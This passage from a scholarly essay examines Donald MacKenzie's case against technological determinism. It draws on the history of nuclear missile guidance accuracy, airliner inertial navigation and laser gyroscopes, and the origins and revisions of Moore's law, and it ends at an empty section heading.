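*P* = 1 − 2^(−(*L*/CEP)²),

assuming that the missile works. The distance *L* grows only as the cube root of the warhead's explosive power. Take a missile whose CEP equals *L*, which has a 50 percent chance. Doubling the power of the warhead raises the chance to about 67 percent, but halving the CEP raises it to 94 percent. To get the same result from a bigger bomb, the designers would need one eight times as powerful.

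The Air Force also had an institutional reason to want accurate missiles. Once Polaris was at sea, the Navy could threaten Soviet cities from submarines that Soviet forces were unlikely to find. If that was enough to deter an attack, it was hard to justify also having a thousand missiles in silos. But Polaris could not destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and the Air Force could offer to do so.

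Graham Spinardi (1990), in *Why the US Navy Went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II*, found that the Navy officers in charge of Polaris wanted it accurate enough to hit cities but no more, partly to avoid competing with the Air Force. The Special Projects Office, which ran the programme, treated accuracy figures as goals and did not delay deployment to meet them. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with missiles that had less range and explosive power than the Navy had wanted.

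One faction in the Navy, the "Great Circle group", disagreed and thought the service should be able to do anything the Air Force could. Its members were disappointed by Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, because the Special Projects Office picked a small warhead of limited use against silos. The Navy accepted Kearfott's star-sighting system for Poseidon only under pressure from the Department of Defense. When the Nixon administration defended the system in public, members of Congress noticed that it would make a first strike on Soviet forces easier, and the government cancelled it in December 1969. According to Spinardi, the Navy's leaders hardly minded, since they had never asked for it.

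The difference in accuracy between Air Force and Navy missiles is the best evidence in the case against technological determinism. A lack of skill doesn't explain it, because Draper's laboratory designed guidance for both services. Nor does the greater difficulty of launching from a moving submarine fully explain it, as a determinist could argue, because a remedy was available in the 1960s and the Navy didn't want it.

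The Navy eventually changed course. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, complained that its missiles were inaccurate and that its staff couldn't explain why they missed. The Navy began a programme to improve accuracy the next year, though without a required figure. Its engineers considered satellite navigation and warheads that would home in on their targets, but chose star sighting, which they understood better. Later in the decade, officials worried that a Soviet attack could destroy American missiles in their silos, and the Air Force had trouble finding a safe place to put the MX missile. A submarine missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos therefore began to look useful.

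The result was Trident II. *Trident II Missiles*, Jeffrey Merkley's (1986) study for the Congressional Budget Office, described it as nearly twice as accurate as Trident I and able to carry larger warheads. Merkley estimated that American submarine missiles could destroy about 28 percent of 2,000 hardened targets in 1986, and that by 2000 the share would rise to more than 85 percent with Trident II but only 32 percent without it. The programme would cost another $26 billion over those years. Spinardi concedes that rivalry inside the Navy doesn't explain its reversal on accuracy, which he traces to a wider shift in American defence policy. A determinist can fairly say that the Navy only delayed accuracy, but the delay lasted about two decades and ended because people outside the Navy wanted more accurate missiles.

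### Whether the engineers created the demand

Air Force officers began planning attacks on Soviet bomber bases around 1950, when only bombers could carry them out and no missile was accurate enough to help. MacKenzie found that the engineers in the guidance laboratories had not created this counterforce strategy, although the laboratories stood to gain from it because its demand for ever greater accuracy was a reliable source of contracts.

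The engineers still influenced what the strategists could ask for. Draper and his colleagues predicted how accurate the next system would be, and their earlier predictions had been accurate enough that officers took new ones seriously. An officer who wanted to destroy silos could then write a predicted figure into a missile's requirements, and the laboratory would receive the money to achieve it. MacKenzie generalized this mechanism to other trajectories, but here it depended on a customer who already wanted the improvement. Navy officers had access to the same predictions but did little with them for years.

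MacKenzie insists that much of this was ordinary politics about careers, budgets and who controlled which mission. He compares it to the politics of any office, which looks "intricate, devious, and boring" to an outsider. People tend to assume that something as terrible as a nuclear arsenal must have grander causes, so they attribute it to either technology itself or a master plan.

### How anyone knows a missile's accuracy

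No country has fired intercontinental missiles in a war, so every accuracy figure is an extrapolation. American crews usually test them by firing from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war the missiles would fly north over the Arctic, where gravity varies differently. Engineers estimate each source of error from test flights and laboratory measurements, then use a mathematical model to calculate the CEP for the untested wartime routes.

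*The New York Review of Books* published an attack on these figures that focused on "bias", the distance between the centre of a scatter of missiles and the target. Missiles can all land close together but far from the target. If the bias on the polar route is unknown, a small scatter in the Pacific does not guarantee a small miss in Russia. Zimmerman thought that critics had made too much of the unknown effects of gravity, and that others had answered them reasonably well. He took more seriously the doubt that a few carefully prepared missiles, fired at leisure, can show how hundreds would perform when crews fired them in haste.

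The number of tests also limits how precisely accuracy can be estimated. According to Merkley, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's guidelines required at least six Trident I test flights a year. Even if those six were typical of the whole force, chance alone would leave an estimate of the CEP uncertain by about a fifth in either direction.

MacKenzie concludes that people construct accuracy figures from tests, models and agreed assumptions, and that people can always challenge them. *Reading Response* (Yanni Loukissas, 2006) quotes his list of how people used doubts about accuracy, which includes arguing for bombers, for cancelling the MX, for radio guidance and for larger warheads. Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers, raised such doubts in his 1964 presidential campaign, as *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) recounts. MacKenzie noticed a pattern in who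 doubted the figures, which he called the "certainty trough". The specialists who produced the figures knew their weaknesses, and opponents of the programme distrusted them most. The most confident people were between these two groups, committed to the missile but not involved in measuring its accuracy.

Loukissas goes too far in complaining that this leaves readers stuck in relativism, with MacKenzie's own claims no better founded than those of the technologists. MacKenzie accepts that the material world can't be shaped at will. He also compiled an appendix of accuracy estimates, from the Atlas missile of 1958 to Trident II, which Zimmerman thought might be the most valuable part of the book. A fall from kilometres to about a hundred metres is much too large for doubts about testing to explain away. Those doubts matter more for the final gains. If a missile's true CEP is twice the official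 one, a 94 percent chance of destroying a silo becomes 50 percent, a difference that would matter to a general planning a first strike.

### Better computers and Soviet missiles

A technological determinist has two good replies to MacKenzie. The first is that computers were improving quickly for reasons that had little to do with missiles, and a better computer makes almost any guidance system more accurate. The second is that the Soviet Union, with a different economy and political system, also built increasingly accurate missiles. If such different societies reached the same result, perhaps the technology could have developed in only one way.

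The argument about computers is partly right, because a more powerful computer let engineers correct for errors they had measured in each gyroscope before launch. But a computer can't correct an error that nobody has measured, so somebody still had to pay for better instruments and years of testing. The first American designers also managed with very little computing power on board by doing most of the calculation on the ground beforehand. Engineers could also use a better computer to make a guidance system cheaper or lighter rather than more accurate, as makers of aircraft navigation systems often did.

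Soviet and American engineers both began with the guidance system of the German V-2 rocket, but their designs diverged. Soviet designers supported their gyroscopes on a film of pressurized gas, while Draper's floated in liquid, and they found ways around the limits of their computers. Zimmerman thought it hard to say which country's solutions were better. This suggests that physics did not require gyroscopes to be floated in liquid. However, the determinist's claim was about the result, greater accuracy, and the fact that two different routes led to it could even support that claim.

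The United States and the Soviet Union were each trying to threaten the other's weapons and protect their own, so each had a reason to follow the other, and they can't be treated as independent cases. Pavel Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how the Soviet missile build-up of the 1970s gave Americans a growing sense of vulnerability, which he argues was mistaken. That fear strengthened the case for the MX and Trident II whether or not it was justified. American analysts had to infer Soviet accuracy from intercepted radio signals and radar. MacKenzie also had to rely on indirect evidence, and his account of Soviet guidance is much thinner than his account of Draper's laboratory.

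France and China are a more useful comparison because they had nuclear missiles but took little part in this contest. Their forces were too small to destroy the Soviet or American arsenal, however accurate each missile was, and neither country pursued accuracy against silos as the superpowers did. They also had less money and fewer specialists, so strategy may not fully explain the difference.

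## Aircraft navigation, arms control and the limits of missile accuracy

Airliners make a better comparison than French or Chinese missiles, because they used much the same instruments as American missiles, but airlines did not need the accuracy required to destroy missile silos. From about 1970, long-distance aircraft such as the Boeing 747 navigated with gyroscopes and accelerometers from companies that also worked for the armed forces. If guidance technology tended to become more accurate regardless of what customers needed, airliner navigation should have improved as missile guidance did.

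### Twenty years at one nautical mile per hour

When airlines first bought inertial navigation systems, the calculated position drifted by about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) for each hour of flight. MacKenzie found that their accuracy was still about the same twenty years later. Engineers had instead improved what airlines paid for, making the systems lighter, cheaper and more reliable.

A navigation error of one nautical mile per hour of flight was good enough for airlines. After a seven-hour Atlantic crossing, an aircraft would be about seven nautical miles off, close enough to pick up radio beacons on the coast, and airlines would accept twice that error. In the early 1970s Draper tried to sell them a more accurate system and failed. Engineers knew how to make such a system, since his laboratory was already building much better gyroscopes for missiles.

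Airliners did eventually become far more accurate, and satellite navigation now gives their position to within tens of metres. A determinist could cite this improvement in reply. But airlines had never objected to accuracy, only to the price of getting it from better gyroscopes. Satellite navigation spared them that expense, because the American military had paid for the satellites and a receiver cost little.

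Bomber navigation differed again, because the US Air Force tightened its accuracy requirement and later relaxed it. Honeywell, an American instrument maker, briefly did well with a gyroscope whose spinning ball was suspended by an electric field and so needed no ordinary bearings. The later relaxation of the requirement is hard to explain as a natural development of the technology.

### The laser gyroscope

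The biggest change in aircraft navigation in these years was the laser gyroscope, which has no spinning wheel. Two beams of laser light travel in opposite directions around a closed loop, usually a triangle. When the loop turns, one beam has slightly further to go than the other. Their frequencies then differ a little, and the combined light pulses, or beats, as the sound of two badly tuned strings does. The number of beats per second is

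Δ*f* = 4*A*Ω / (*λP*),

where *A* is the area of the loop, *P* its perimeter, *λ* the wavelength of the light and Ω the rate of turn in radians per second. With red light and a triangle whose sides are 14 centimetres long, the Earth's own rotation produces about nine beats a second. An airliner's gyroscope has to register a turn of about a hundredth of a degree per hour, which produces one beat every 160 seconds or so.

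Engineers at Sperry, another American gyroscope maker, got the first laser gyroscope working in January 1963, but it took twelve more years to make one accurate enough for an aircraft. At slow rates of turn, light scattering off imperfect mirrors pulled the two beams to the same frequency, and the beats vanished. Honeywell's team solved this by shaking the gyroscope, with some randomness so that small errors did not build up. Many engineers disliked the idea because the device's supposed attraction was that it had no moving parts. In Air Force tests in 1975, the position error of Honeywell's system grew by less than one nautical mile per hour.

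That only brought the laser system level with the mechanical systems already in service, but Boeing's engineers wanted it for the new 757 and 767 because its output was digital, it was ready soon after a pilot switched it on, and it was expected to need fewer repairs. It also suited the modern image Boeing wanted for the aircraft. But it was bulkier than the newest mechanical systems, and an industry committee was about to set a standard box size for airliner navigation units. Honeywell's staff met every member individually before the decisive meeting in 1978, and the committee chose a box 25 percent larger than the mechanical systems needed. By 1990 Honeywell had perhaps 90 percent of the world market for inertial navigation in civil aircraft.

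Some engineers doubted even the claim about repairs. Honeywell advertised 8,000 hours between failures, but sceptics pointed out that it was comparing its system with older military ones, and that the roomy box kept the electronics cool. The argument hardly mattered by then, because after the 1975 tests nearly every firm in the business expected lasers to win and moved its development money to them. The vice-president of engineering at Kearfott, the company behind the Navy's star-sighting system, dropped a promising mechanical design after hearing of Honeywell's success. By the end of the 1980s laser systems looked clearly better for aircraft, but nobody would spend the tens of millions of dollars needed to find out whether mechanical gyroscopes could have kept up.

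In *Machines and Us*, a review of MacKenzie's essays, the geographer Livingstone takes this to mean that the laser gyroscope succeeded largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy and not through any intrinsic superiority. MacKenzie claims only an element of self-fulfilling prophecy. He is right to be cautious, because a gyroscope that stopped working at slow rates of turn would have failed whatever the industry believed. Once Honeywell had a device about as good as its rivals, expectations determined which type of gyroscope firms would improve, while the airlines' needs still determined how accurate it had to be.

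The laser gyroscope was least successful in uses that required the most accuracy. In 1984 Honeywell and its competitor Litton received a total of about $136 million to develop laser guidance for a proposed small intercontinental missile. The missile's gyroscopes had to drift by no more than a ten-thousandth of a degree per hour, and preferably a tenth of that, which is close to the limit that quantum effects set for laser gyroscopes of a practical size. The Air Force took the Draper laboratory's advice and chose a modified version of the MX's mechanical system instead.

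### The plateau in missile accuracy

By the 1980s missile guidance was becoming hard to improve. General John Hepfer, who had managed the MX programme, told MacKenzie that accuracy had reached a plateau. Engineers had dealt with the large sources of error one by one, leaving hundreds of small ones of similar size.

The rule for combining independent errors shows why this is such a bad position for an engineer. If there are *N* sources, each contributing an error *s*, the total is

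*σ* = *s*√*N*.

With 200 equal sources of error, eliminating one lowers the total error by a quarter of one percent. To halve the total, engineers would have to eliminate 150 of the sources or halve all 200. When a single source dominates, a laboratory can promise a large gain from one project, and an officer can put that gain in a budget request. Sponsors are much harder to find for 150 projects that have no visible effect until most of them are finished.

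The sponsor also had less to gain from further accuracy. Once a missile's CEP fell to half the distance at which its warhead destroys a silo, even perfect guidance could add only six percentage points to its chance of success. If one missile in ten fails in flight, improving reliability can add more.

MacKenzie noticed that the objection to better guidance had changed accordingly. In the 1940s, critics such as Gamow said it was impossible. Four decades later, the usual response was "who needs it?" Accuracy therefore plateaued partly for technical reasons and partly because there was less demand for improvement. Further progress was still possible, but the hundreds of errors Hepfer described made it expensive just when its military value was shrinking.

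### Whether a treaty could have stopped it

Twenty years earlier, well-informed people had thought that nothing could stop the trend. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told Congress in 1969 that there was no way to halt progress in guidance accuracy. Improvements came out of laboratories, where a treaty could not restrict them. Ruina did not favor the arms race, and many supporters of arms control shared his view of accuracy and put their effort into limiting the number of missiles.

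MacKenzie replies that a better gyroscope in a laboratory does not by itself make missiles more accurate. Somebody has to pay for the gyroscope, a factory has to make it in quantity, and crews have to fire missiles to find the errors that appear only in flight. The civil record also weakens Ruina's case. If guidance had been improving everywhere on its own, missile designers could have borrowed the results, but airlines were not paying for anything useful to missile designers.

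Of these stages, flight testing is the easiest for another country to watch, because radar and satellites can detect a long-range missile launch. MacKenzie suggested that a ban on flight tests might have stopped missiles from becoming more accurate. Laboratories could still have tested gyroscopes in centrifuges and aircraft. Space launches would have provided some experience too, though putting a satellite into orbit doesn't test how a warhead falls through the atmosphere. But no general could have known whether a new system worked well enough to rely on in a first strike. Confidence in existing missiles would also have declined, which supporters of a ban could see as an advantage but the armed forces would not.

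Governments discussed a milder version. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter offered the Soviet Union a package of limits. According to his description, available through The American Presidency Project, it included a maximum of six test firings a year for intercontinental missiles and six for medium-range ones. A record of the proposals held by the National Security Archive links the limit on tests to a freeze on new types of intercontinental missile. The Soviet government rejected the package.

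A limit of six test flights a year would have slowed the work without stopping it. Measuring a CEP to within 5 percent from the points of impact alone takes about 100 flights, or nearly seventeen years at that rate. But engineers learn much more from each flight than where the missile lands, because onboard instruments measure how the guidance system behaves. Only a complete or near-complete ban would have achieved what MacKenzie had in mind.

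MacKenzie makes a good case that accuracy depended on flight tests and that both sides could have checked for them. But the ban was never tried, so he can't show that either government would have signed it, and the fate of Carter's package suggests that they would not have. His argument still weakens Ruina's claim that the trend couldn't be stopped because laboratories were impossible to control. Ruina may have been right that nobody would stop it, but the reason would have been political, because the superpowers wanted accurate missiles or feared being without them.

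### Missile accuracy after the Cold War

The years since 1990 are a better test than the ban, because the Soviet Union's collapse removed much of the reason for the contest while flight testing continued.

The MX was the most accurate American land-based missile. The Air Force retired the last one in 2005, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze Big Effect*, and moved some MX warheads to the older Minuteman III, which it fitted with a new guidance system. The Navy kept Trident II, which had entered service in 1990.

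By public estimates, the best American missile of 2017 was no more accurate than the best of 1986. The MX entered service in 1986 with a CEP of under 100 metres, and *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) gives Trident II a CEP of about 100 metres. If the CEP had gone on halving every five years, it would have been below two metres by 2017. Public estimates could easily be wrong by twenty or thirty metres, but an error of that size would not explain the difference. American missiles did become more accurate on average, because the older ones caught up. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) puts the CEP of the most advanced American missile at 183 metres in the mid-1980s and the average for American missiles at 90 to 120 metres by 2010. The 183 metres belongs to the Minuteman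 III of 1985, one year before the MX entered service, so these figures do not show that the best missile improved after 1986.

Press also gives a more recent figure of about 60 metres, but this improvement comes from a new fuze (the device that sets off the warhead), not from warheads falling closer to the target.

Kristensen and colleagues explain how the fuze works. An explosion anywhere inside a dome-shaped volume above a silo destroys the silo. The old fuze went off at a fixed height, so a warhead flying slightly too far would pass through the dome and explode beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up. A warhead that is higher than planned will land long, so the fuze sets it off earlier, inside the dome. Planners also move the aim point about one CEP beyond the target, so that most errors are ones the fuze can correct.

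The fuze raises a 100-kiloton Trident warhead's chance of destroying a very hard silo from about 50 percent to 86 percent. Better guidance could have produced the same gain only by cutting the CEP by about 40 percent, from 100 metres to 60, which is where Press's figure comes from. The Navy had already used this type of fuze on its larger Trident warhead. It planned only five flight tests for the new version between 2001 and 2008, which would have fit easily within Carter's proposed limit.

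The armed forces wanted to destroy silos, and when guidance stopped improving they found another way to do it. A determinist could say that the trend had only changed form, which is a fair objection to relying on CEP alone. But the new fuze had institutional sponsors with their own reasons. Kristensen and colleagues trace it partly to the planned retirement of the MX, which would have left the Navy with only 400 warheads suited to the hardest targets. The Navy was protecting a mission, much as the Air Force had done in the 1960s.

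Press and a fellow political scientist, Keir Lieber, describe a larger change in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They estimate that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance when they wrote. They attribute the increase to better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position. Under the formula for silos, the ratio of lethal distance to CEP must become about five times as large to produce that increase. Replacing a 100-kiloton warhead with a 455-kiloton one increases the ratio by a factor of about 1.7, and most of the rest has to come from accuracy. Much of the gain came with Trident II, which the Navy ordered during the Cold War and which entered service in 1990, so the gain is weak evidence of progress after the Cold War.

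Satellite navigation has offered greater accuracy for decades. According to Press, American nuclear missiles generally use no outside signals except star sightings, because a nuclear war could destroy or disrupt the satellites, an enemy could falsify the signals, and any receiver gives an attacker a way into the weapon. The Air Force chose inertial over radio guidance in the 1950s for similar reasons. Where the armed forces wanted more precision, they obtained it. The B61-12 nuclear bomb, for example, reportedly lands within about 30 metres of its target without satellite help.

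Current work on American land-based missiles is mostly meant to keep them in service. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2018) describes new motors, guidance systems and other parts intended to make Minuteman III last through 2030. Its replacement, since named Sentinel, was then due around 2029. Replacing the guidance system can also improve accuracy, and Press credits the upgraded Minuteman III with a CEP of about 120 metres, which would still make it less accurate than the MX.

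The record supports MacKenzie's argument against technological determinism. Missile accuracy levelled off without a treaty and well short of what satellites would have allowed, and civil accuracy had levelled off long before, at a figure a hundred times less demanding. The record gives less support to the idea that the trend was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Diminishing returns had set in before the Cold War ended, so the loss of a rival can't fully explain the plateau, and neither cause has much to do with people ceasing to believe in the trend. In 2017, about thirty years after the trend ended for ballistic missiles, Lieber and Press still expected weapons to "grow even more accurate".

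## How Moore's law became a target, 1965 to 1991

In the early 1960s, most microchips went into expensive machines such as the Minuteman missile, because a chip cost more than the same circuit wired together from separate parts. Gordon Moore, the director of research at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected chips to become the cheapest way to buy electronics. In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to predict the industry's next ten years, and he gave figures and dates. Because his forecast was published, historians can look it up and investigate who planned by it, whereas they have to piece together what missile designers expected.

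### The cheapest size of chip

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his argument on the cost per component. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many transistors and other components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But one defect could ruin a whole chip, and a chip with more components was more likely to have one. Beyond a certain number of components, a manufacturer had to throw away so many chips that the cost per component rose again.

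A simple model shows how the two effects balance. Suppose that making a chip costs *C*, whether or not it works, and that a fatal defect occurs on average once in every *m* components. If defects fall at random, a chip with *n* components works with probability *e*^(−*n*/*m*), and each component on a working chip costs

*c*(*n*) = (*C*/*n*) × *e*^(*n*/*m*).

This cost is lowest when *n* = *m*. If *m* is 50, a component costs more than twice as much on a 10-component chip as on a 50-component chip, and five times as much on a 200-component chip. When engineers halve the defect rate, the cheapest number of components per chip doubles.

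Moore estimated in 1965 that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components, and he expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970. To look further ahead, he drew a line through actual products, from the single transistor of 1959 to a chip with about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. The number of components had doubled every year, and ten more doublings gave 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had first drawn the line, through five points, in an internal company paper.

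The cost argument is that larger chips become cheaper if there are fewer defects, but the date depended on firms paying engineers to remove defects as quickly as before. Moore saw no physical obstacle to this and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed." He assumed that firms would make the effort as long as it was profitable.

Moore doesn't seem to have meant the forecast as a target. He told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), an interview for *Scientific American*, that its precision hardly mattered to his argument that chips would make electronics cheap. Others were also making forecasts. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled a 1964 panel at which Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates, the basic circuits of a computer, on a single wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. Moore and his colleagues, who were struggling to make a handful,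 thought this was ridiculous, but the industry eventually managed it. There is no sign that anyone used Knowles's figure as a goal, so a bold forecast can come true without influencing the result.

### The revision of 1975

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had founded in 1968 with fellow Fairchild engineer Robert Noyce. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) worked out what had increased the number of components per chip since 1959. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area, for a combined increase of 640 times. Doubling every year required an increase of about 65,000 times, so a factor of about 100 remained to be explained. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had found ways to stop wasting space between components.

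Moore thought that cleverer design could add little more. The newest chip on his graph was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that stores information as small packets of electric charge and passes them from one cell to the next. The cells lay side by side and needed no contacts of their own, so there was hardly any wasted space to remove. Further growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, and he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

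Moore didn't expect the slowdown to start at once, because Intel was developing larger CCD memories that would keep the annual doubling going for a while. But the chips' packaging gave off alpha particles, radiation that wiped out stored bits, and CCDs were especially sensitive to it. Intel never sold the larger memories. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) acknowledged that the rate had changed immediately, not five years later. Five more years of annual doubling would have multiplied the number of components by 32, but doubling every two years multiplied it by less than six.

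"I knew too much," Moore said of this mistake in 2006. Intel had committed engineers and money to the CCD memories and had good reason to want them to work, but that did not reduce the effect of alpha particles on them.

Even the two-year figure was rough. Moore had assumed that larger chips and finer lines supplied half of the earlier growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, but by his own numbers they supplied nearly 60 percent. That share was a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 21 months. In 1995 he said he should have trusted that calculation, because it matched the later record better than two years did.

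### Eighteen months and other versions

Moore credited the name "Moore's law" to Carver Mead, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology. By the 1980s, many people were giving the doubling time as 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Gibbs. He told Engineer Live that the figure probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, and that it referred to computing power. It seems to have included gains from faster processors as well as from more transistors. However, Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that processor speeds in the 1980s were rising too slowly to justify the figure.

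Historians have made mistakes about the law too. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) wrongly gives the doubling period in Moore's 1975 revision as 18 months. It also omits a "not" from a sentence in his 1965 article, which makes him appear to doubt that annual doubling would last ten years, when he had seen no reason to doubt it.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
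|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the cheapest chip | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years, from about 1980 | 32-fold |
| Common version, 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| Common version, 1990s | Computing power at a fixed price | 18 months | about 100-fold |

The change from the cheapest chip to the most complex one affected which chips belonged on the graph. In the late 1960s, manufacturers could have made larger chips than anyone knew how to use. Moore plotted nothing for 1965 to 1968 because no product of those years came close to the limit. In 1979 he published figures for Intel's recent chips, and most had between a tenth and a thousandth of the curve's component count. The curve therefore showed the most complex chip manufacturers could make and was a poor guide to ordinary chips.

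### A law that people revised to fit

MacKenzie noticed a gap in the research on why chips kept improving. Scholars have since filled some of it, but they disagree about whether Moore's law contributed much to the improvement.

Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, argued in 2006 that Moore's law is a series of laws, each suited to the industry of its time. In 1965 chips competed on price with separate components, so Moore reasoned from cost. In 1975 chips had uses that separate components could not match, and he reasoned from technology. By 1995 he was plotting only memory chips and processors. People kept using the same name, and Noyce helped them overlook the changes when he reprinted Moore's 1975 graph in two widely read articles in 1977, with a caption that left out how selective the graph was.

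Mollick calculated that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months in memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. He takes this to be the rate that the industry came to call Moore's law, and thinks people settled on that rate only after they had seen it. But his figure leaves out the growth in chip area that Moore had included, so the number of transistors per chip must have grown faster.

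If Mollick is right about the revisions, the law's long record of accuracy is not evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a forecast that people adjust to match events will look accurate whether or not it influenced anyone. A fair test requires a forecast that was not revised before the outcome was known, and Moore's published papers contain two such forecasts.

The 1965 forecast was fairly accurate. By Moore's later count, the CCD memory of 1975 had about 32,000 components, half the number he had predicted, which is only a year late with annual doubling. But he told Mollick in 2005 that he didn't think anybody had been planning a business around his 1975 forecast, or even paying attention to it. If so, the fastest growth in the law's history came before the industry was using it as a target, just as computing had been improving before there were microchips. People are more likely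 to have acted on the 1975 forecast. It got the later rate roughly right, but it also predicted five years of faster growth that did not happen.

### Tuomi's denial

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, goes further than Mollick, arguing that Moore's law never described the industry accurately and did not drive it. Intel's processors doubled their transistor count about every 22 months in the first decade and about every 33 months after that. Within the Pentium families of the 1990s, the count doubled only every 54 months.

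Prices also fell more slowly than the popular versions implied. Studies available around 1990 found that the price of computing, adjusted for quality, had dropped by 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate, a price halves in 23 to 37 months. Tuomi gives 32 to 45 months, which is too long, but both ranges are above the popular figure of 18 months.

His case against the two-year version is weaker. By his own figures, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 24 or 25 months. Growth was uneven in between. The Pentium II of 1997 had fewer than half the transistors that steady two-year doubling from 1971 would have produced, which put it between two and three years behind schedule. A delay that long would matter a great deal to someone building a factory, but it hardly affects whether there was a trend. Tuomi's reply, a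 good one, is that processors caught up largely because the product changed. Intel began putting memory on the same chip, and memory packs transistors more densely.

Whether the law was accurate is also a separate question from whether it drove the industry, since builders who finish a house three months late may still have worked to the schedule all year. Tuomi's better argument against the law as a driver concerns demand. In his account, calculators, personal computers and the internet each arrived in time to create buyers for chips that might otherwise have gone unsold, and software makers kept using up whatever power the chips supplied. This demand didn't depend on buyers knowing about Moore's law.

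But Tuomi, the law's sharpest critic, also describes a practice that is hard to reconcile with his denial. At the beginning of the 1960s, Noyce promised to sell Fairchild's chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall. According to Tuomi, this became standard in the industry, which was "continuously falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold. A firm that sets its prices this way has to cut its costs or lose money. The low price also attracts customers, whose orders help to pay for the improvement. Noyce made his promise before Moore's article appeared, so he was relying on a general expectation of falling costs. Still, the practice is a clear example of the mechanism MacKenzie had in mind.

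### Intel's use of the law

The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat other firms. Intel could not keep pace with the law alone, because it bought materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies, which had to improve at the same rate. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and later helped set up the published roadmaps of the 1990s.

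This would explain how a forecast became a target. A company that makes chip-etching equipment has to start work years before anyone uses the machine, so it needs to know roughly how fine the lines will have to be by then. If Intel persuades its suppliers that the industry will keep to the curve, they have a date and a specification to work towards. Van Lente described promises turning into requirements in much the same way, though here one firm with a clear interest in the result did much of the persuading.

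Moore's recollections support only part of this. He admitted that the 1965 article was a pitch for integrated circuits, which fits the idea that he used the law to sell chips. But he also said that he had expected little precision and that nobody was using the 1975 version to plan. Lécuyer drew on interviews, Moore's papers, and speeches by Andrew Grove, who later ran Intel. Records from the time are usually more reliable than a man's memory of his own influence thirty years later.

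Even so, "designed" seems too strong for the early years. In 1965 Moore was answering a magazine's question. In 1975 he lowered the rate because he thought engineers were running out of space to save on the chip. He set no goals for Fairchild or Intel in either paper. More likely, he made a forecast, and he and his colleagues later found uses for it.

If Lécuyer is right about those uses, MacKenzie's mechanism was at work, but it needed someone to promote it. Profit remains a rival explanation. Intel would have wanted smaller transistors with or without the law, so the law probably added only coordination, by helping separately owned companies to be ready at the same time.

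### Japanese competition in memory chips

Mollick thinks foreign competition did the most to determine the pace. It worked mainly through the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that serve as a computer's main memory. Every few years manufacturers brought out a new generation with four times the capacity of the last. Rival firms' chips were interchangeable, so buyers chose largely by price. Because costs fell quickly as production grew, the first firm to sell a new generation could cut its price before its rivals had started selling theirs.

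Until the late 1970s nearly all the manufacturers were American, and if most of them ran late, the whole generation of chips was late. From 1976 to 1979, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid about 40 percent of its cost. The companies concentrated on manufacturing methods.

In the generation of DRAM chips that stored 64 kilobits (64K), American firms tried to get ahead by building in techniques they would need for the next generation, 256K, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of world DRAM sales. Two American companies, Motorola and Texas Instruments, kept up only by redesigning their chips at enormous cost.

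Firms in this market lost money if they fell behind the pace, and the Americans had also lost money by trying to get too far ahead of it. MacKenzie had described the expected rate of progress in supercomputers as a similar spur and limit. But a slow DRAM firm could lose money as prices fell even if nobody in the industry had heard of Moore's law. Competition explains why firms had to avoid being late, but it doesn't by itself show that they used the curve to decide what counted as late.

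Some evidence suggests that they did, at least in part. Moore told Gibbs that the law was "the best thing I ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry." He said the industry had previously seemed to move in random directions, which was a problem for Japanese companies that planned from the top. Once they noticed that each new generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next. Moore was a rival recalling events, and he was half joking. But the American firms' mistake supports his account, since they were preparing for a 256K chip before they had a 64K chip to sell. Both sides took the capacity of the next chip for granted, though there is less evidence that either took its date from Moore.

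### When people began to plan by the curve

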